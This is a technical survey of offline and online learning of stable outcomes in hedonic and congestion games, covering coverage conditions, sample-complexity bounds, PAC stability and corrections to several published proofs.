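Covariance coverage implies pair coverage, because if two agents could meet in a slot after a deviation but never do so in the log, the log has no information in that direction and the inequality fails. Covariance coverage doesn't imply size coverage, although Cohen describes it as the stricter condition. A counterexample has four agents who each choose one of two slots, and a logging policy that picks at random among the six ways to split them two and two. Each agent meets every other agent separately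 in each slot, so in a long log covariance coverage holds with c close to 1/18 or better, whatever the stable outcome is. But size coverage fails, because both slots always have exactly two members in the log, while any move away from a pure stable outcome changes two slot sizes by one, and a mixed outcome also produces other sizes.

Cohen proves that covariance coverage is sufficient but does not claim that it is necessary. It is not necessary when values are symmetric. For example, suppose each of the three consultants must choose one room, and the log alternates between all three in finance and all three in logistics. The trio formula gives all six pair values. From these, the learner can compute that it is stable for Ana and Ben to share logistics while Cleo is in finance.

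Covariance coverage still fails. It can hold only at an outcome with all three in the same room, because in any other outcome somebody could move and meet exactly one colleague, which never happens in the log. Neither such outcome is stable. With everyone in finance, Ben gets −0.3 and would leave, and with everyone in logistics, Cleo gets −0.2 and would leave.

Suppose Cohen's learner has to output a pure outcome from this log. Any outcome that splits the three has a surrogate gap of at least 12, because two people meet without the third and their bonuses never shrink. If everyone is in logistics, the surrogate gap approaches 0.2 as the log grows. The learner therefore outputs that outcome, which has a true gap of 0.2 however many records there are, even though the totals are enough to find an outcome with a gap of zero.

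### Cohen's Theorem 5

If covariance coverage holds, Cohen's Theorem 5 states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\varphi^{\mathrm{out}})\le 4\sqrt{\frac{n^2k\,\beta}{c\,M}}+\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

Corollary 2 turns this into a number of records:

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{16\,n^2k\,\beta}{c\,(\varepsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}})^2}$$

Since β is of order n²k times a logarithm, the requirement grows as n⁴k²/c. The logarithm contains M, so M appears on both sides and one has to solve for it by trial. As with the per-pair result, Cohen calls the bound optimal only in its dependence on ε.

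The proof bounds the expected bonus at φ* and after each deviation, then applies Theorem 1. Let E be the expected matrix in the coverage condition. Replacing V by the smaller matrix I + McE can only increase the bonus, and its average is then at most

$$\sqrt{\beta}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{trace}\big[(I+McE)^{-1}E\big]}.$$

Each eigenvalue λ of E contributes λ/(1 + Mcλ), which is less than 1/(Mc), to the trace. E has at most n²k eigenvalues, which gives the factor n²k in the theorem.

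Cohen states the same bound for pure strategies, but this step gives a much better one. If φ* is pure and an agent deviates to a single action, the average is over only one indicator vector, so E has one non-zero eigenvalue and the factor n²k disappears. Theorem 1 requires only deviations of this kind, and a symmetric game always has a pure stable outcome. So whenever covariance coverage holds at a pure outcome, the number of records falls to 16β/(cε²) with perfect optimisation.

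Cohen also describes a logging policy that meets the condition. It starts from a pure stable outcome and picks uniformly among that outcome and the joint actions in which one agent joins or leaves a single slot, nk + 1 joint actions in all. Once the log has at least 8(nk + 1) log((nk + 1)/δ) records, covariance coverage holds with

$$c=\frac{1}{2nk^4}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten agents, five slots and δ = 0.05, this takes about 2,800 records, and c is 1/12,500.

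The log can leave out larger changes because utilities add up across slots. If an agent changes three memberships at once, its new indicator vector is the sum of the three vectors with one change each, minus two copies of the original. The policy therefore doesn't have to cover all $2^k-1$ actions of every agent. The proof overstates the stable outcome's weight in the log, but the result still holds for two or more slots. A corrected calculation gives a larger constant, $1/\big(2(nk+1)(k^2-k+1)\big)$, which is about 1/2,100 in the example.

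The policy proves that good logs exist, but a firm couldn't use it to collect them because it would first have to know a stable outcome. With Cohen's constant, the number of records in Corollary 2 grows as n⁵k⁶ instead of n⁴k².

### The noise in a total

An error bar has to grow with the noise. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, prove the kind of bound that the bonus relies on. They describe the noise by a scale R, which is 1 for a draw between −1 and 1. If S is the sum of the indicator vectors, each multiplied by the noise in its total, their theorem implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

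$$\sqrt{S^{\top}V^{-1}S}\ \le\ R\,\sqrt{\log\det V+2\log(1/\delta)}.$$

The bound is proportional to R. The version in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) has the same factor and also uses a matrix of the form I plus a sum. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) also notes the proportionality.

Cohen's proof uses the bound with R = 1. That would be correct if every total lay between −1 and 1, but the model limits only each pair's draw to that range. A total can be the sum of k(n−1) independent draws, and the scale of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of draws. R can therefore be as large as $\sqrt{k(n-1)}$, which is 6.7 for ten agents and five slots.

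The bound also requires the noise in each observation to average zero given all earlier observations. Cohen's regression violates this because it includes the totals of all agents, and two agents who meet share a draw. If Ana and Ben meet only each other, their totals are the same number, so the noise in Ben's total is no longer random given Ana's.

Both problems have the same repair, which is not in Cohen's paper. V has no entries that link the unknowns of different agents, so the learner can run a separate regression for each agent and get the same estimates. Each agent has only (n−1)k unknowns, and the noise in its own totals is independent from one record to the next. If no agent joins more than s slots, the correct multiplier is

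$$\sqrt{\beta'}=\sqrt{(n-1)k}+\sqrt{s(n-1)}\,\sqrt{(n-1)k\,\log(1+sM/k)+2\log(n/\delta)}.$$

The first term covers the pull towards 0, and the factor $\sqrt{s(n-1)}$ is the noise scale.

For ten agents, five slots, a million records and δ = 0.05, Cohen's multiplier is 121. The corrected one is 78 if each agent joins one slot and 175 if agents may join all five. With one slot per agent, the missing noise factor is harmless at ordinary values of δ because Cohen counts n times as many unknowns as any one agent has, which offsets it. With many overlapping coalitions, Cohen's error bars are narrower than the proof justifies, though they may still hold in practice because bounds of this type are conservative.

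### What the coarser feedback costs

A learner with per-pair data can always add up each agent's scores, so any method that works with totals also works with per-pair records of the same joint actions. On the same log, per-pair feedback is therefore at least as informative as per-group feedback, and the best possible learner never needs more records with per-pair feedback than with per-group feedback.

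Cohen's bounds seem to say the opposite. The number of records grows as n⁷k² with per-pair feedback, multiplied by the square of the size coefficient, and as n⁴k²/c with per-group feedback. In the earlier example, five agents each choose one of two slots by coin toss, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Suppose the stable outcome is a three–two split. The size coefficient is then 6.4 and c is about 0.10. This allows a comparison on one log, with perfect optimisation:

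| | Per-pair feedback | Per-group feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's bounds | 180 billion | 56 million |
| Corrected bounds for this pure outcome | 27,000 | 340,000 |

Cohen's bounds imply that showing only group totals, instead of each pair's utility, would reduce the data requirement by a factor of about 3,000. Under the corrected bounds, per-group feedback requires more data than per-pair feedback, as it should. The per-pair figure comes from counting how often pairs meet, and the per-group figure combines the corrected multiplier with the better bound for pure outcomes.

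Even the corrected figures are only upper bounds. Each guarantees that one method succeeds with that many records, but the method might succeed with far fewer. The difference between two upper bounds depends on how loose each one is, so it doesn't measure how many more records a learner needs when it sees only totals. Showing that a learner needs more records with totals would require a proof that no learner can succeed with fewer than some number of them, and that this number exceeds what is enough with per-pair feedback.

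The two bounds also use different measures of the log's quality. In the coin-toss log, any two agents share a given slot a quarter of the time, however many agents there are. But c can fall to 1/(2n), because the learner has to separate the effects of partners who come and go together in more combinations as n grows. A formula that leaves this dependence on n inside c makes the per-group requirement look less sensitive to n than it is.

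How many more records a learner needs with totals than with per-pair scores depends on the log. If each agent meets only one partner per record, every total is a pair's score and the learner needs no extra records. The same is true of the trio, as long as both members of a pair receive the same random noise. If each member's score had its own independent noise, averaging the two scores would estimate the pair's value with a third of the variance that the trio formula gives, so the learner would need three times as many records with totals. In the earlier two-agent example, no number of records is enough, because the totals cancel.

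## Congestion games: when only the number of users matters

A driver choosing a road cares how many other cars are on it, not who is driving them. Congestion games, which Rosenthal introduced in 1973, model such choices. There are n players and F facilities, such as roads, servers or websites, and each player picks a set of facilities. A facility f with α users gives each of them the same reward, with mean $r_f(\alpha)$. A player's total reward is the sum of the rewards from the facilities it uses.

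Jiang and colleagues tested their offline method on a network of five roads. With four drivers, the mean rewards are:

| Road | Runs from | Runs to | Mean reward with α users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | upper junction | −α/5 |
| B | upper junction | destination | −1 |
| C | upper junction | lower junction | 0 |
| D | start | lower junction | −1 |
| E | lower junction | destination | −α/5 |

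The rewards are negative because they stand for travel time. The paper prints road E's reward with a plus sign, but the paradox it then describes requires a minus. A driver can take AB, DE or the shortcut route ACE. If all four take ACE, each gets −0.8 + 0 − 0.8 = −1.6. A driver who switched to AB or DE would get −1.8, so the outcome is stable. If the city closed road C, two drivers would take AB and two DE, and each would get −1.4. Adding a road can thus make every driver slower, an effect called the Braess paradox. As with uniform mixing, a gap of zero doesn't mean that the players do well. *Learning in Structured Multi-agent Systems with Provable Guarantees* (Cui, 2025) studies how a planner could learn to correct this with taxes when it sees only the equilibrium that follows each tax.

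Every congestion game has a pure stable outcome. The potential is

$$\Phi=\sum_f\ \sum_{j=1}^{\alpha_f} r_f(j),$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the number of users of facility f. A player who joins a facility with α users adds $r_f(\alpha+1)$ to this sum, which is exactly the reward it gets there, and a player who leaves subtracts exactly what it gives up.

### One driver's trips inform all the others

The unknowns are the nF numbers $r_f(\alpha)$, or 20 in the road example. Since these numbers do not depend on who the users are, the log doesn't have to include each driver trying each route. Suppose the first driver picks one of the three routes at random, while the other three drivers always take ACE. The log then contains only three joint actions. Unilateral coverage would require nine, the one in which all four drivers take ACE and the eight in which one of them switches to another route.

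But the three are enough if the log records a separate reward for each road. In the record where the first driver takes AB, road A has four users and road B has one. Any other driver who switched from ACE to AB would produce the same counts, and so the same rewards.

A consulting firm could not use its records this way. If Ana is the only one who ever tries logistics, the firm cannot learn from her reviews how Ben would do there, even on a team of the same size.

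Jiang and colleagues' condition, "one-unit deviation", is size coverage with facilities in place of slots. It is the right condition for congestion games.

### How many records are enough

The method is the surrogate minimisation that Cohen also uses. For each facility and number of users, the learner averages the rewards in the matching records. It puts an error bar on each average, with the formula that Cui and colleagues had used for learners that can experiment:

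$$\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{\max(N_f(\alpha),1)}},\qquad \iota=2\log\frac{4(n+1)F}{\delta},$$

where $N_f(\alpha)$ is the number of records in which facility f had α users. A player's bonus is the sum of the error bars for the facilities it uses.

Let C be the size coefficient, defined as before but for facilities. Jiang and colleagues prove that with M records and probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{Gap}\le\frac{8\sqrt{n+1}\;C\,\iota\,F}{\sqrt M}.$$

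If the learner outputs only pure outcomes, √3 replaces √(n+1). The paper states a constant of 2 for this case, but its proof gives 8.

The proof is sound, unlike the corresponding one for coalitions, but it wastes a factor of √C. After a deviation to a single action from a pure stable outcome, each facility has one definite number of users, and the log contains that number with probability at least 1/C. The error bar is then at most $2\iota\sqrt{C/M}$. Adding up at most F of these and applying Theorem 1 gives

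$$\mathrm{Gap}\le 8\,\iota F\sqrt{\frac{C}{M}}.$$

The number of records therefore grows with C instead of C². For six drivers, five roads, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this makes a large difference:

| Log | C | Records, Jiang and colleagues' pure-outcome bound | Records, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first driver varies | 3 | 63 million | 7 million |
| Every driver picks a route at random | 729 | 3.7 trillion | 1.7 billion |

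The second coefficient is large because all six drivers take the shortcut in only one record out of 3⁶ = 729. In the slot model, such a coefficient can be a false alarm, but on a road, the reward with six users appears nowhere else in the log.

Jiang and colleagues simulated games with one to six drivers and generated 16 logs for each setting. The gap approached zero with both kinds of log, but it did so with far fewer records when only one driver varied. With that kind of log, the speed of learning barely changed as the number of drivers rose from two to six. These results agree with the theory, but the game is easy because ACE is each driver's best route whatever the others do. The learner therefore never has to work out which driver should take which route. The simulations also cover only logs with a separate reward for each road.

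### One missing count

To show that the condition can't be weakened, Jiang and colleagues use two games in which five drivers each either take a single road or stay at home and get 0. Each driver on the road gets 1, unless the road has exactly two drivers in the first game or five in the second, in which case each gets −1. The log contains only records with one, three or four drivers on the road, so it looks the same in both games.

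Every pure outcome has a gap of at least 1 in one of the games. For example, with four users, the fifth driver would gain 1 by joining in the first game but lose 1 by joining in the second.

According to the theorem, the gap is at least 1/2 for every output, but this is false for mixed strategies. If each driver independently uses the road with probability 0.87, the gap is below 0.13 in both games. The proof wrongly treats the gap of a mixture as the average of the gaps of its outcomes. Cohen's Theorem 2 contains the same mistake.

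The impossibility itself still holds. If a strategy were stable in both games, any driver who mixed would have to be indifferent in both. This would require that half the time exactly one of the other four drivers uses the road, and the other half all four do. But if drivers choose independently and the number using the road is sometimes one and sometimes four, it must also sometimes be two or three. So no driver can mix, and no pure outcome is stable in both games. Because the gap changes continuously with the probabilities, there is a positive threshold such that no output brings the gap below it in both games.

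### Two websites, and only total sales

Size coverage stops being enough when the log holds only each player's total. Jiang and colleagues' example has two players and two facilities. In their advertising story, the players are products and the facilities are websites, and a product may appear on both sites, one or neither. The mean reward of each ad is:

| | Site 1, one ad | Site 1, two ads | Site 2, one ad | Site 2, two ads |
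|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| Second game | 1 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/4 |

The log contains three joint actions in equal shares. In one, both products are on both sites, and each gets 1/2 − 1 = −1/2 in the first game and −1/4 − 1/4 = −1/2 in the second. In the other two, one product is on both sites and gets 2, while the other is on neither and gets 0. Each product's total is the same in both games, even though the log includes each site with one ad and with two. A single record with separate figures for the sites would be enough to tell the games apart.

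In the first game, both products should use site 1, because it is worth using even when shared. In the second, one product should leave, because a shared site loses money. A learner that must output a pure outcome has a gap of at least 1/4 in one of the games.

The paper's bound of 1/8 is again too high for mixed strategies. If one product is always on site 2, the other never is, and each is on site 1 with probability 0.87, the gap is below 0.08 in both games.

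A correct bound is 0.068, by an argument that is not in the paper. Let $s_i$ be the probability that product i is on site 1, and suppose the gap is at most g in both games. In the first game, site 1 is always worth at least 1/2, so product i could gain at least $(1-s_i)/2$ by always using it. Both probabilities must therefore be at least 1 − 2g. In the second game, product i could then gain

$$s_i\left(\tfrac54 s_j-1\right)\ \ge\ (1-2g)\left(\tfrac14-\tfrac52 g\right)$$

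by leaving site 1. At g = 0.068, the right-hand side is 0.069, which is already more than g, and for smaller g it is larger still.

Jiang and colleagues use ridge regression to learn from totals, under a covariance condition that has the same form as Cohen's condition for per-group feedback. Their regression has fewer unknowns because all players share one list of nF rewards, whereas Cohen's learner estimates n²k values. For a log of quality c, their bound on the number of records grows as n²F²/c, compared with n⁴k²/c for Cohen's.

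Like Cohen's, the error bars understate the noise in a total, here by a factor of up to √F, and are computed as if totals that share random draws were independent. Fitting a separate regression for each player would lose the advantage of the shared list. A learner could instead keep the total of one randomly chosen player from each record and widen the error bars by √F, but this would require roughly n times as many records.

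Totals are a realistic kind of feedback. *Totoro+* (Ching, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the routing of data for many machine-learning jobs over a shared network as a congestion game with bandit feedback. However, the system replans its routes as it runs instead of relying on a fixed log.

### Only the sum over all players

A log can be coarser still. Suppose a second company wants to learn from the first one's advertising but can see only where the ads ran and the total sales in the first company's financial reports. Each record then contains a single number for the whole game. For a record of the four drivers in which the first took AB and the others took ACE, the three levels of detail, leaving out noise, are:

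| Feedback | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Per facility | A −0.8, B −1, C 0, E −0.6 |
| Per player | First driver −1.8, each of the others −1.4 |
| Whole game | −6.0 |

Another pair of games with two products and two sites shows that the covariance condition for players' totals is too weak at this level. In both games, a single ad on site 1 earns 1 and two ads on site 2 earn −1 each. The games differ in the other two cases:

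| | Site 1, two ads | Site 2, one ad |
|---|---|---|
| Third game | 1/2 | −1 |
| Fourth game | −1/2 | 1 |

The log contains three kinds of record. When both products are only on site 2, the sum is −2. When one is on site 1 and the other is nowhere, the sum is 1. When one is on both sites and the other only on site 1, the sum is twice the reward of a shared site 1 plus the reward of a single ad on site 2. This is 1 − 1 = 0 in the third game and −1 + 1 = 0 in the fourth. With separate totals, the product on both sites would show −1/2 in the third game and 1/2 in the fourth. (The paper's 2023 conference version instead gives a single ad on site 1 a reward of 3 in the third game, which is outside the range the model allows.)

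Here the paper's bound of 1/4 is correct, even for mixed strategies, and we can prove it by looking only at site 2. In the third game, an ad on site 2 always loses 1, so with a gap of at most 1/4, each product can use site 2 with probability at most 1/4. In the fourth game, a product could then gain at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 by always using site 2, which is more than 1/4.

Learning from whole-game sums is still possible with a suitable log. If a facility has α users in one record and none in another, and nothing else changes, the two sums differ by α times its reward. Jiang and colleagues use this idea to build a log of at most 3F + 1 joint actions, where F is the number of facilities. It contains a stable outcome and three variations for each facility: one with no users, one with one user fewer and one with one user more. The method suits advertising, where a product can drop one site and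 keep the rest, but not road networks, where a driver can't drop one road from a route and still reach the destination.

They prove that this log satisfies a stricter covariance condition, with c = 1/(24F³), in which each record contributes one equation for the sum instead of one for each player. Their example log of players' totals has c = 1/(2nF⁴). With ten players and five facilities, these constants are 1/3,000 and 1/12,500, so the printed bounds imply that the coarser log needs about a quarter as many records.

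The noise explains most of this. If ten players share a facility, the whole-game sum includes that facility's random draw ten times. The noise in a sum can be n√F times as large as in a single draw, but the proof assumes it is no larger. Correcting for this multiplies the number of records needed by up to n²F = 500 for whole-game sums and up to F = 5 for players' totals.

### The two models side by side

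A slot becomes a facility if all its pairs have the same value and that value depends only on the size of the group. If each pair in a group of α players is worth $w_\ell(\alpha)$, every member gets $(\alpha-1)\,w_\ell(\alpha)$, which depends only on α.

Cohen's impossibility games are of this type and closely follow the congestion games, although the February 2026 version of Cohen's paper does not cite Jiang and colleagues' paper. Adding one to every number of users in the single-road example gives slot 1 of Cohen's six-agent games. The logged numbers one, three and four become two, four and five, and the bad numbers two and five become three and six. The same change turns the first pair of advertising games into slots 1 and 2 of Cohen's three-agent games.

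That second translation fails because an agent who enters an empty slot meets nobody and gets 0, whereas a single ad on an unused website earns 1, so an unused website always attracts a product. Because entering an empty slot gives 0, Cohen's two games share a stable outcome, which leaves slot 1 empty.

The table compares the conditions, using the corrected condition for fixed pair values. It gives the number of unknowns for ten agents and five slots or facilities.

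| Game | What the log shows | Unknowns | Sufficient condition | Necessity proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Reward of each facility | 50 | Size coverage | Yes: one missing count can make learning impossible |
| Congestion | Total of each player | 50 | Covariance coverage | No |
| Congestion | Sum over all players | 50 | Stricter covariance coverage | No |
| Slots with fixed pair values | Utility of each pair | 225 | Pair coverage (Cohen: size coverage) | Yes, for pair coverage: one missing pair can make learning impossible |
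| Slots with fixed pair values | Total of each agent | 225 | Covariance coverage | No, and it is not necessary when values are symmetric |

For the three rows with "No", the constructions show only that the condition from the next finer level of feedback is too weak. They don't rule out a condition between the two that would also be enough.

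## Other guarantees: typical coalitions and learners that can experiment

So far, an outcome has counted as stable only if no agent gains from any move, even into a team that nobody has tried, which is why the log needs coverage. The learner can do without coverage if it accepts an outcome that is stable only against the kinds of teams found in its data, or if it runs its own trials instead of relying on a fixed log.

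### Stability against typical coalitions

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984, judges a learner on fresh data from the same source as its samples. In a hedonic game, each sample is a group S drawn from a distribution D, together with the exact utility that each member gets from it. The learner predicts utilities v* for all groups, and it succeeds if

$$\Pr_{S\sim D}\big[v^*(S)\neq v(S)\big]<\varepsilon.$$

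A class of games is PAC learnable if, for any distribution, a polynomial number of samples is enough to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

Sliwinski and Zick apply the same standard to stability. A group blocks a partition if all its members strictly prefer it to the groups they are in. A partition π is ε-PAC stable if

$$\Pr_{S\sim D}\big[S\text{ blocks }\pi\big]<\varepsilon.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must either output such a partition or correctly report that the game has no core-stable partition, meaning one that no group blocks.

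This standard needs no coverage condition because the samples and the test come from the same distribution. If a fresh group blocks a partition with probability at least ε, the chance that none of M samples blocks it is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^M\le e^{-\varepsilon M}$. Ten agents have 115,975 possible partitions. By a union bound over these, with ε = δ = 0.05, 294 samples are enough to rule out every partition that fails the standard with 95% probability, so any partition that no sample blocks meets it. Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023) use a general version of this fact in *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* and credit it to Jha and Zick.

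A group that D never produces can't count against the outcome. In the earlier example of two agents who never meet in the log, every learner has a gap of at least 1/2 in one of the two games. But the PAC standard is trivial to meet in this example, because the learner can keep the two agents apart. That outcome passes whether they are worth 1 or −1 to each other, since D never produces the pair.

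The learner still has to know how much the agents like the groups it proposes, and those groups may not be among the samples. Sliwinski and Zick show that a partition is safe if it is core stable for the predicted utilities and those utilities don't overstate the value of anyone's group in it. If a fresh group blocks such a partition, its members prefer it to their current groups, which are worth at least as much as predicted. If the predictions for the fresh group are right, it also blocks the partition in the predicted game, which is impossible because the partition is core stable there. So a fresh group can block the partition only if the predictions for it are wrong, which is rare. The learner needs pessimistic estimates for the current groups, as with the surrogate gap, but it doesn't need optimistic ones for deviations.

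### Which games can be learned or stabilised

Whether a learner can meet these standards depends on how agents judge groups. The first five rows come from Sliwinski and Zick and the last three from Fioravanti and colleagues.

| An agent judges a group by | Utilities learnable? | PAC-stable outcome learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of its values for the members | Yes | No |
| The average of these values | Yes | No |
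| The worst member | Yes | No |
| The best member, preferring smaller groups | Yes | Yes, with informative utilities |
| Its favourite subset of the group | No | Yes, with informative utilities |
| Size alone | Yes | No |
| The subsets it most wants to avoid | No | Yes, if the learner knows the value of being alone |
| Numbers of friends and enemies | Yes | Yes |

Utilities are informative if the learner can tell from them whether an agent's favourite member or subset differs between two groups.

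The proof for the first row uses five agents at a round table. Each values its left-hand neighbour at 2 and its right-hand neighbour at 1, and the samples are the five pairs of neighbours. If all the other values are −4, every partition is blocked by at least one of these pairs, so the learner must report that no core-stable partition exists. If all the other values are zero or more, putting everyone in one coalition is core stable. The samples are the same in both cases, so the learner can't determine which answer is correct.

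Fioravanti and colleagues turn this kind of argument into a general test. If a class of games is stabilisable, then for any set of samples, either a single partition withstands the sampled groups in every game in the class that agrees with the samples, or none of those games has a partition that withstands them.

For games in which an agent judges a group by its favourite subset, Sliwinski and Zick give a method that needs

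$$(2n^4+2n^3)\Big\lceil\tfrac1\varepsilon\log\tfrac{2n^3}{\delta}\Big\rceil$$

samples, or about 4.7 million for ten agents with ε = δ = 0.05. The learner never works out the full preferences, which would take exponentially many numbers. It approximates each agent's favourite subset by intersecting sampled groups that the agent rates equally for that subset, and it puts agents together with the members of their favourite subsets.

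Igarashi, Sliwinski and Zick (2019), in *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions*, restrict who can work with whom instead. The agents are the nodes of a network, and each would rather be alone than in a group that the network doesn't connect. Preferences are otherwise arbitrary. Even a star network, with one agent linked to all the others, has $2^{n-1}$ connected groups that include the central agent. Each group can have its own value, so the utilities are not learnable.

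A stable outcome is nevertheless learnable if the network is a forest (has no cycles). The learner picks a root for each tree and works upwards from the leaves. For each agent i, it considers the connected sampled groups made up of i and agents below i. It keeps those that every other member likes at least as much as the group already chosen for that member. It then chooses i's favourite among them, or leaves i alone if i prefers that. Finally, it works down from the root, forming the root's group first and then the groups chosen for the highest remaining agents.

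Every group in the result is either a sampled group or a single agent, so the learner knows how much each member values it. If a newly sampled group blocks the result, its highest member prefers it to the group chosen for that member, and the other members would have accepted it. With $\lceil (n/\varepsilon)\log(n/\delta)\rceil$ samples, the probability of drawing such a group is below ε/n for each possible highest member, so it is below ε in total. For ten agents and ε = δ = 0.05, this takes 1,060 samples. Igarashi and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of samples is still enough when the learner doesn't know the forest.

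A single cycle in the network removes the guarantee. The simplest case is a triangle, with the three pairs as equally likely samples. Each agent prefers pairing with the next agent around the triangle to pairing with the previous one. Suppose the learner sees only these rankings. In one game consistent with them, every agent likes being alone best and being in the group of three least, so the sampled pairs block only the group of three. A second game swaps those two preferences, so the pairs block every partition except the group of three. Whatever the learner proposes, a fresh sample blocks it with probability at least 1/3 in one of the two games.

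### When every coalition is possible

These counterexamples use distributions that produce only a few groups. Fioravanti and colleagues therefore also study distributions under which every group is possible and none is more than λ times as likely as another. This coverage condition on whole groups makes games in which players judge a group by its worst member stabilisable.

The method mostly pairs agents, matching each agent it picks with the remaining partner that agent seems to like best. If all groups are equally likely, a newly drawn group contains about half the agents. A group containing Ana has a 1/128 chance of including none of her seven least-liked colleagues. If her partner isn't one of those seven, she prefers fewer than 1% of the groups containing her to her current pair.

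In *ε-fractional core stability in Hedonic Games*, Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023) define a partition as ε-fractionally core stable if fewer than a fraction ε of all possible groups block it. One of their results is for games in which each agent either approves of another or doesn't, and its utility is the number of group members it approves of divided by the size of the group. Deciding whether such a game has a core-stable partition is thought to be even harder than NP-complete problems. An efficient method can find an ε-fractionally core-stable partition, with ε shrinking roughly as $2^{-n^{1/3}/124}$ for $n$ agents. This is a result about enormous games, because the method relies on a set of $n^{1/3}/124$ agents who would rarely want to leave, and this number reaches one only at about 1.9 million agents.

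The method first recovers everyone's preferences exactly. If $v_i(j)$ is 1 when agent i approves of j and 0 otherwise, each sampled group S that contains i gives one equation:

$$\sum_{j\in S,\ j\neq i}v_i(j)=|S|\,v_i(S).$$

The learner can solve for all n − 1 unknowns if n − 1 of the equations are independent (full rank). Two colleagues who always appear together would prevent this, just as they prevent a learner from separating their values in noisy totals. When all groups are equally likely, $16\log(n/\delta)+4n$ samples are enough, or 125 for ten agents and δ = 0.05. The result therefore still depends on coverage, which here comes from the assumption about how the samples arise.

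The guarantee allows many blocking groups. For games in which agents care only about the size of their group and like sizes less the further they are from a favourite, Fioravanti and colleagues can reach $\varepsilon=4/2^{n/4}$ under the uniform distribution. With 40 agents, this is about 0.4% of all groups, which allows 4.3 billion to block. There are only 820 groups of one or two agents, so all of them could block the outcome. Fioravanti and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may prefer to be alone.

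These results also concern a different kind of deviation, in which a group leaves together rather than one player moving alone. Suppose Ana works with Ben and Cleo works with Dan. The partners in each pair are worth 0.4 to each other, while Ana and Cleo are worth 0.8 to each other. Ana and Dan are worth −1 to each other, as are Ben and Cleo, and Ben and Dan are worth 0. No one gains by moving alone to the other pair, so the partition is Nash stable, but it isn't core stable because Ana and Cleo would both gain by leaving together. A partition can also be core stable without being Nash stable. In the earlier example where Ana likes Ben and he dislikes her, keeping them apart isn't Nash stable because Ana would gain by joining Ben, but it is core stable because he won't agree to form a pair. A PAC-stable outcome may therefore have a large gap, even if no group blocks it.

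### Learners that choose what to try

A learner that can experiment doesn't have to weaken the definition of stability. Researchers usually measure its performance by Nash regret, the sum of the gaps of the strategies $\varphi^t$ that the agents play over T rounds:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Gap}(\varphi^t).$$

If the regret is at most $C\sqrt T$, the average gap is at most $C/\sqrt T$. At least one round therefore has a gap of at most ε once T reaches $C^2/\varepsilon^2$.

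Cui and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for congestion games before the work on offline learning. Their learner controls all the players, like a navigation app that gives every driver a route. In each round, it adds an error bar to the average reward it has recorded for each facility and number of users. These optimistic rewards define another congestion game, in which the learner finds a nearly stable pure outcome. The players carry out that outcome, and the learner records the rewards.

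Suppose the outcome **a** is stable in the optimistic game up to a small error $\epsilon_0$. If a player deviates, its true reward is at most its optimistic reward, which exceeds the optimistic reward at **a** by at most $\epsilon_0$. The optimistic reward at **a** exceeds the true one by at most two bonuses. Therefore,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\mathbf a)\le 2\max_i b_i(\mathbf a)+\epsilon_0.$$

Unlike the offline bound in Cohen's Theorem 1, this bound does not contain the bonuses of the deviations. If a deviation has a wide error bar and might be attractive, it stops **a** from being stable in the optimistic game, so the learner plays another outcome. If the outcome the learner plays has wide error bars, playing it narrows them, whereas an offline learner can only avoid such an outcome.

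The regret bound follows by counting. There are nF averages for n players and F facilities, and each round adds at most F observations. An average with N observations contributes at most about $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt N\le2\sqrt N$ to the sum of the error bars, apart from a logarithmic factor. The total is largest when the FT observations are spread evenly over the nF averages:

$$2\sqrt{nF\cdot FT}=2F\sqrt{nT}.$$

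The learner therefore needs on the order of nF²/ε² rounds, leaving out logarithms.

Cui and colleagues interpret their bound as showing only that play comes close to stability at least once, and they leave explicitly finding such an outcome to future work. This learner can find one by computing the right-hand side of the inequality for the gap in every round and keeping the outcome for which it was smallest, though the paper doesn't use this method.

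When players report only totals, the learner estimates the rewards by ridge regression. It gives all players the same bonus, the largest that any of them needs, so that the optimistic game still has a potential. The regret bound rises to $nF^{3/2}\sqrt T$ and the number of rounds to $n^2F^3/\varepsilon^2$. Unlike those in the offline version, the error bars allow for the greater noise in a total, but the analysis also treats players' totals from the same round as independent.

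Cui and colleagues also give a method for players who see only their own actions and rewards. Its bounds are much larger, and halving ε multiplies the number of rounds by 64 instead of 4.

### Online learning of coalitions

In *Online Learning of Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Cohen and Agmon had a central learner choose partitions to minimise the agents' total dissatisfaction, and all preferences were revealed after each round. *Online Learning of Coalition Structures by Selfish Agents* (Cohen and Agmon, 2025) studies stability under partial feedback. Each of n agents joins one of n slots per round, pair values are the same in every slot, and the agents pool their data. The method is again to find a nearly stable outcome of an optimistic game.

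With per-pair feedback, the stated regret is of order $n^{3/2}\sqrt T$. The optimistic game is also a symmetric game with fixed pair values, so it has a potential, and a counting argument like the one for congestion games gives the same order of regret with ordinary error bars.

With totals, the stated regret is of order $n^3\sqrt T$, but here the method has two problems. The learner keeps a separate average and error bar for each exact group, and Cohen and Agmon claim that the optimistic game still has a potential. In a potential game, the movers' gains add up to zero over any series of moves that ends where it began. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a slot, all their values are 0, and there is no noise. Ana leaves for an empty slot, Ben follows, Ana returns, and then Ben returns. If b(S) is the error bar for group S, the optimistic gains add up to

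$$b(\text{Ana})-b(\text{Ben, Cleo})+b(\text{Ana, Cleo})-b(\text{Ben}).$$

If these groups have occurred two, one, four and five times respectively, the sum is −0.24 times a positive constant, so the game has no potential. The method's improving moves may then never end.

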